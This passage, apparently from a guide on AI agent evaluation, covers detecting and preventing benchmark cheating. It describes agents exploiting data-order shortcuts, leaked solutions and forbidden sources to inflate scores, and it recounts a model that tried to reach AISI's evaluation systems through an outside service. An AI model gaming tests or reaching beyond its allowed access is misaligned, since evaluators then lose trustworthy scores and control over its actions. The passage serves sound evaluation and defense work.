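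Some cheating looks like legitimate work. In one constructed test in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, the task was to work out cause and effect from data, but the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent that assumed this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. A reviewer would have to know how the benchmark generated its data to see that the order gave away much of the answer. A model that remembers an answer may also leave no trace of having done so.

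The transcript also may not show which files the agent could reach, exactly what the grader received, or where the final score came from. Zheng and colleagues recorded such facts from the system that ran the evaluation. Their method identified cheating with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that had only the transcripts. They were testing their own method, and their collection mixes ordinary runs with runs in which someone had prompted the agent to cheat, so accuracy on ordinary runs alone could differ.

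Finally, transcripts can't show weaknesses that no agent has exploited yet. If evaluators had read only the transcript of the agent that wrote a genuine program to combine the tables, they might have left the expected results where the next agent could find them.

### Using both kinds of check

Evaluators should run test agents before real models, because test agents can prevent faults from affecting real runs. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. If AISI had run a reference agent first, its failure would have shown that something was wrong.

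Evaluators should review the transcripts whenever they run a new model, and the reference solution helps here too. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewers became more reliable when they had the intended solution. A different solution is only a reason to look more closely, since an honest agent may have solved the task correctly in another way.

Reviewers' findings can then lead to changes in the benchmark. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations without internet access, and in cyber evaluations it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites. It also rewrote its CVE-Bench instructions to state that causing the required effect without exploiting the specified weakness counts as failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms in the transcript review.

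If violations are frequent, CAISI suggests adding a judge that checks each transcript and fails any run that breaks the rules. This judge becomes part of the rubric, so designers should test it too. It should pass the reference agent and other honest solutions, and fail an agent that gets the right answer from a forbidden source.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of both kinds of check. The Laguna developers found that all four agent benchmarks they used were open to cheating, either through code history in the environment that leaked solutions or through web searches. They removed this history from the affected benchmarks before producing their scores. They then checked the runs for cheating with a judge and manual review, and found no significant amount.

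When a transcript does show a successful exploit, designers can measure its effect by closing the loophole and running the same model on the same tasks again. The inflation is

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score without it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* reports gaps of 0.447 to 1.00 in five cases. Some of these come from repaired graders or constructed tests rather than new runs, and all five are cases where a shortcut had already affected the score, so they are not typical of benchmarks in general. A gap near zero would mean that the loophole had hardly affected that model's score, though a later model might still exploit it.
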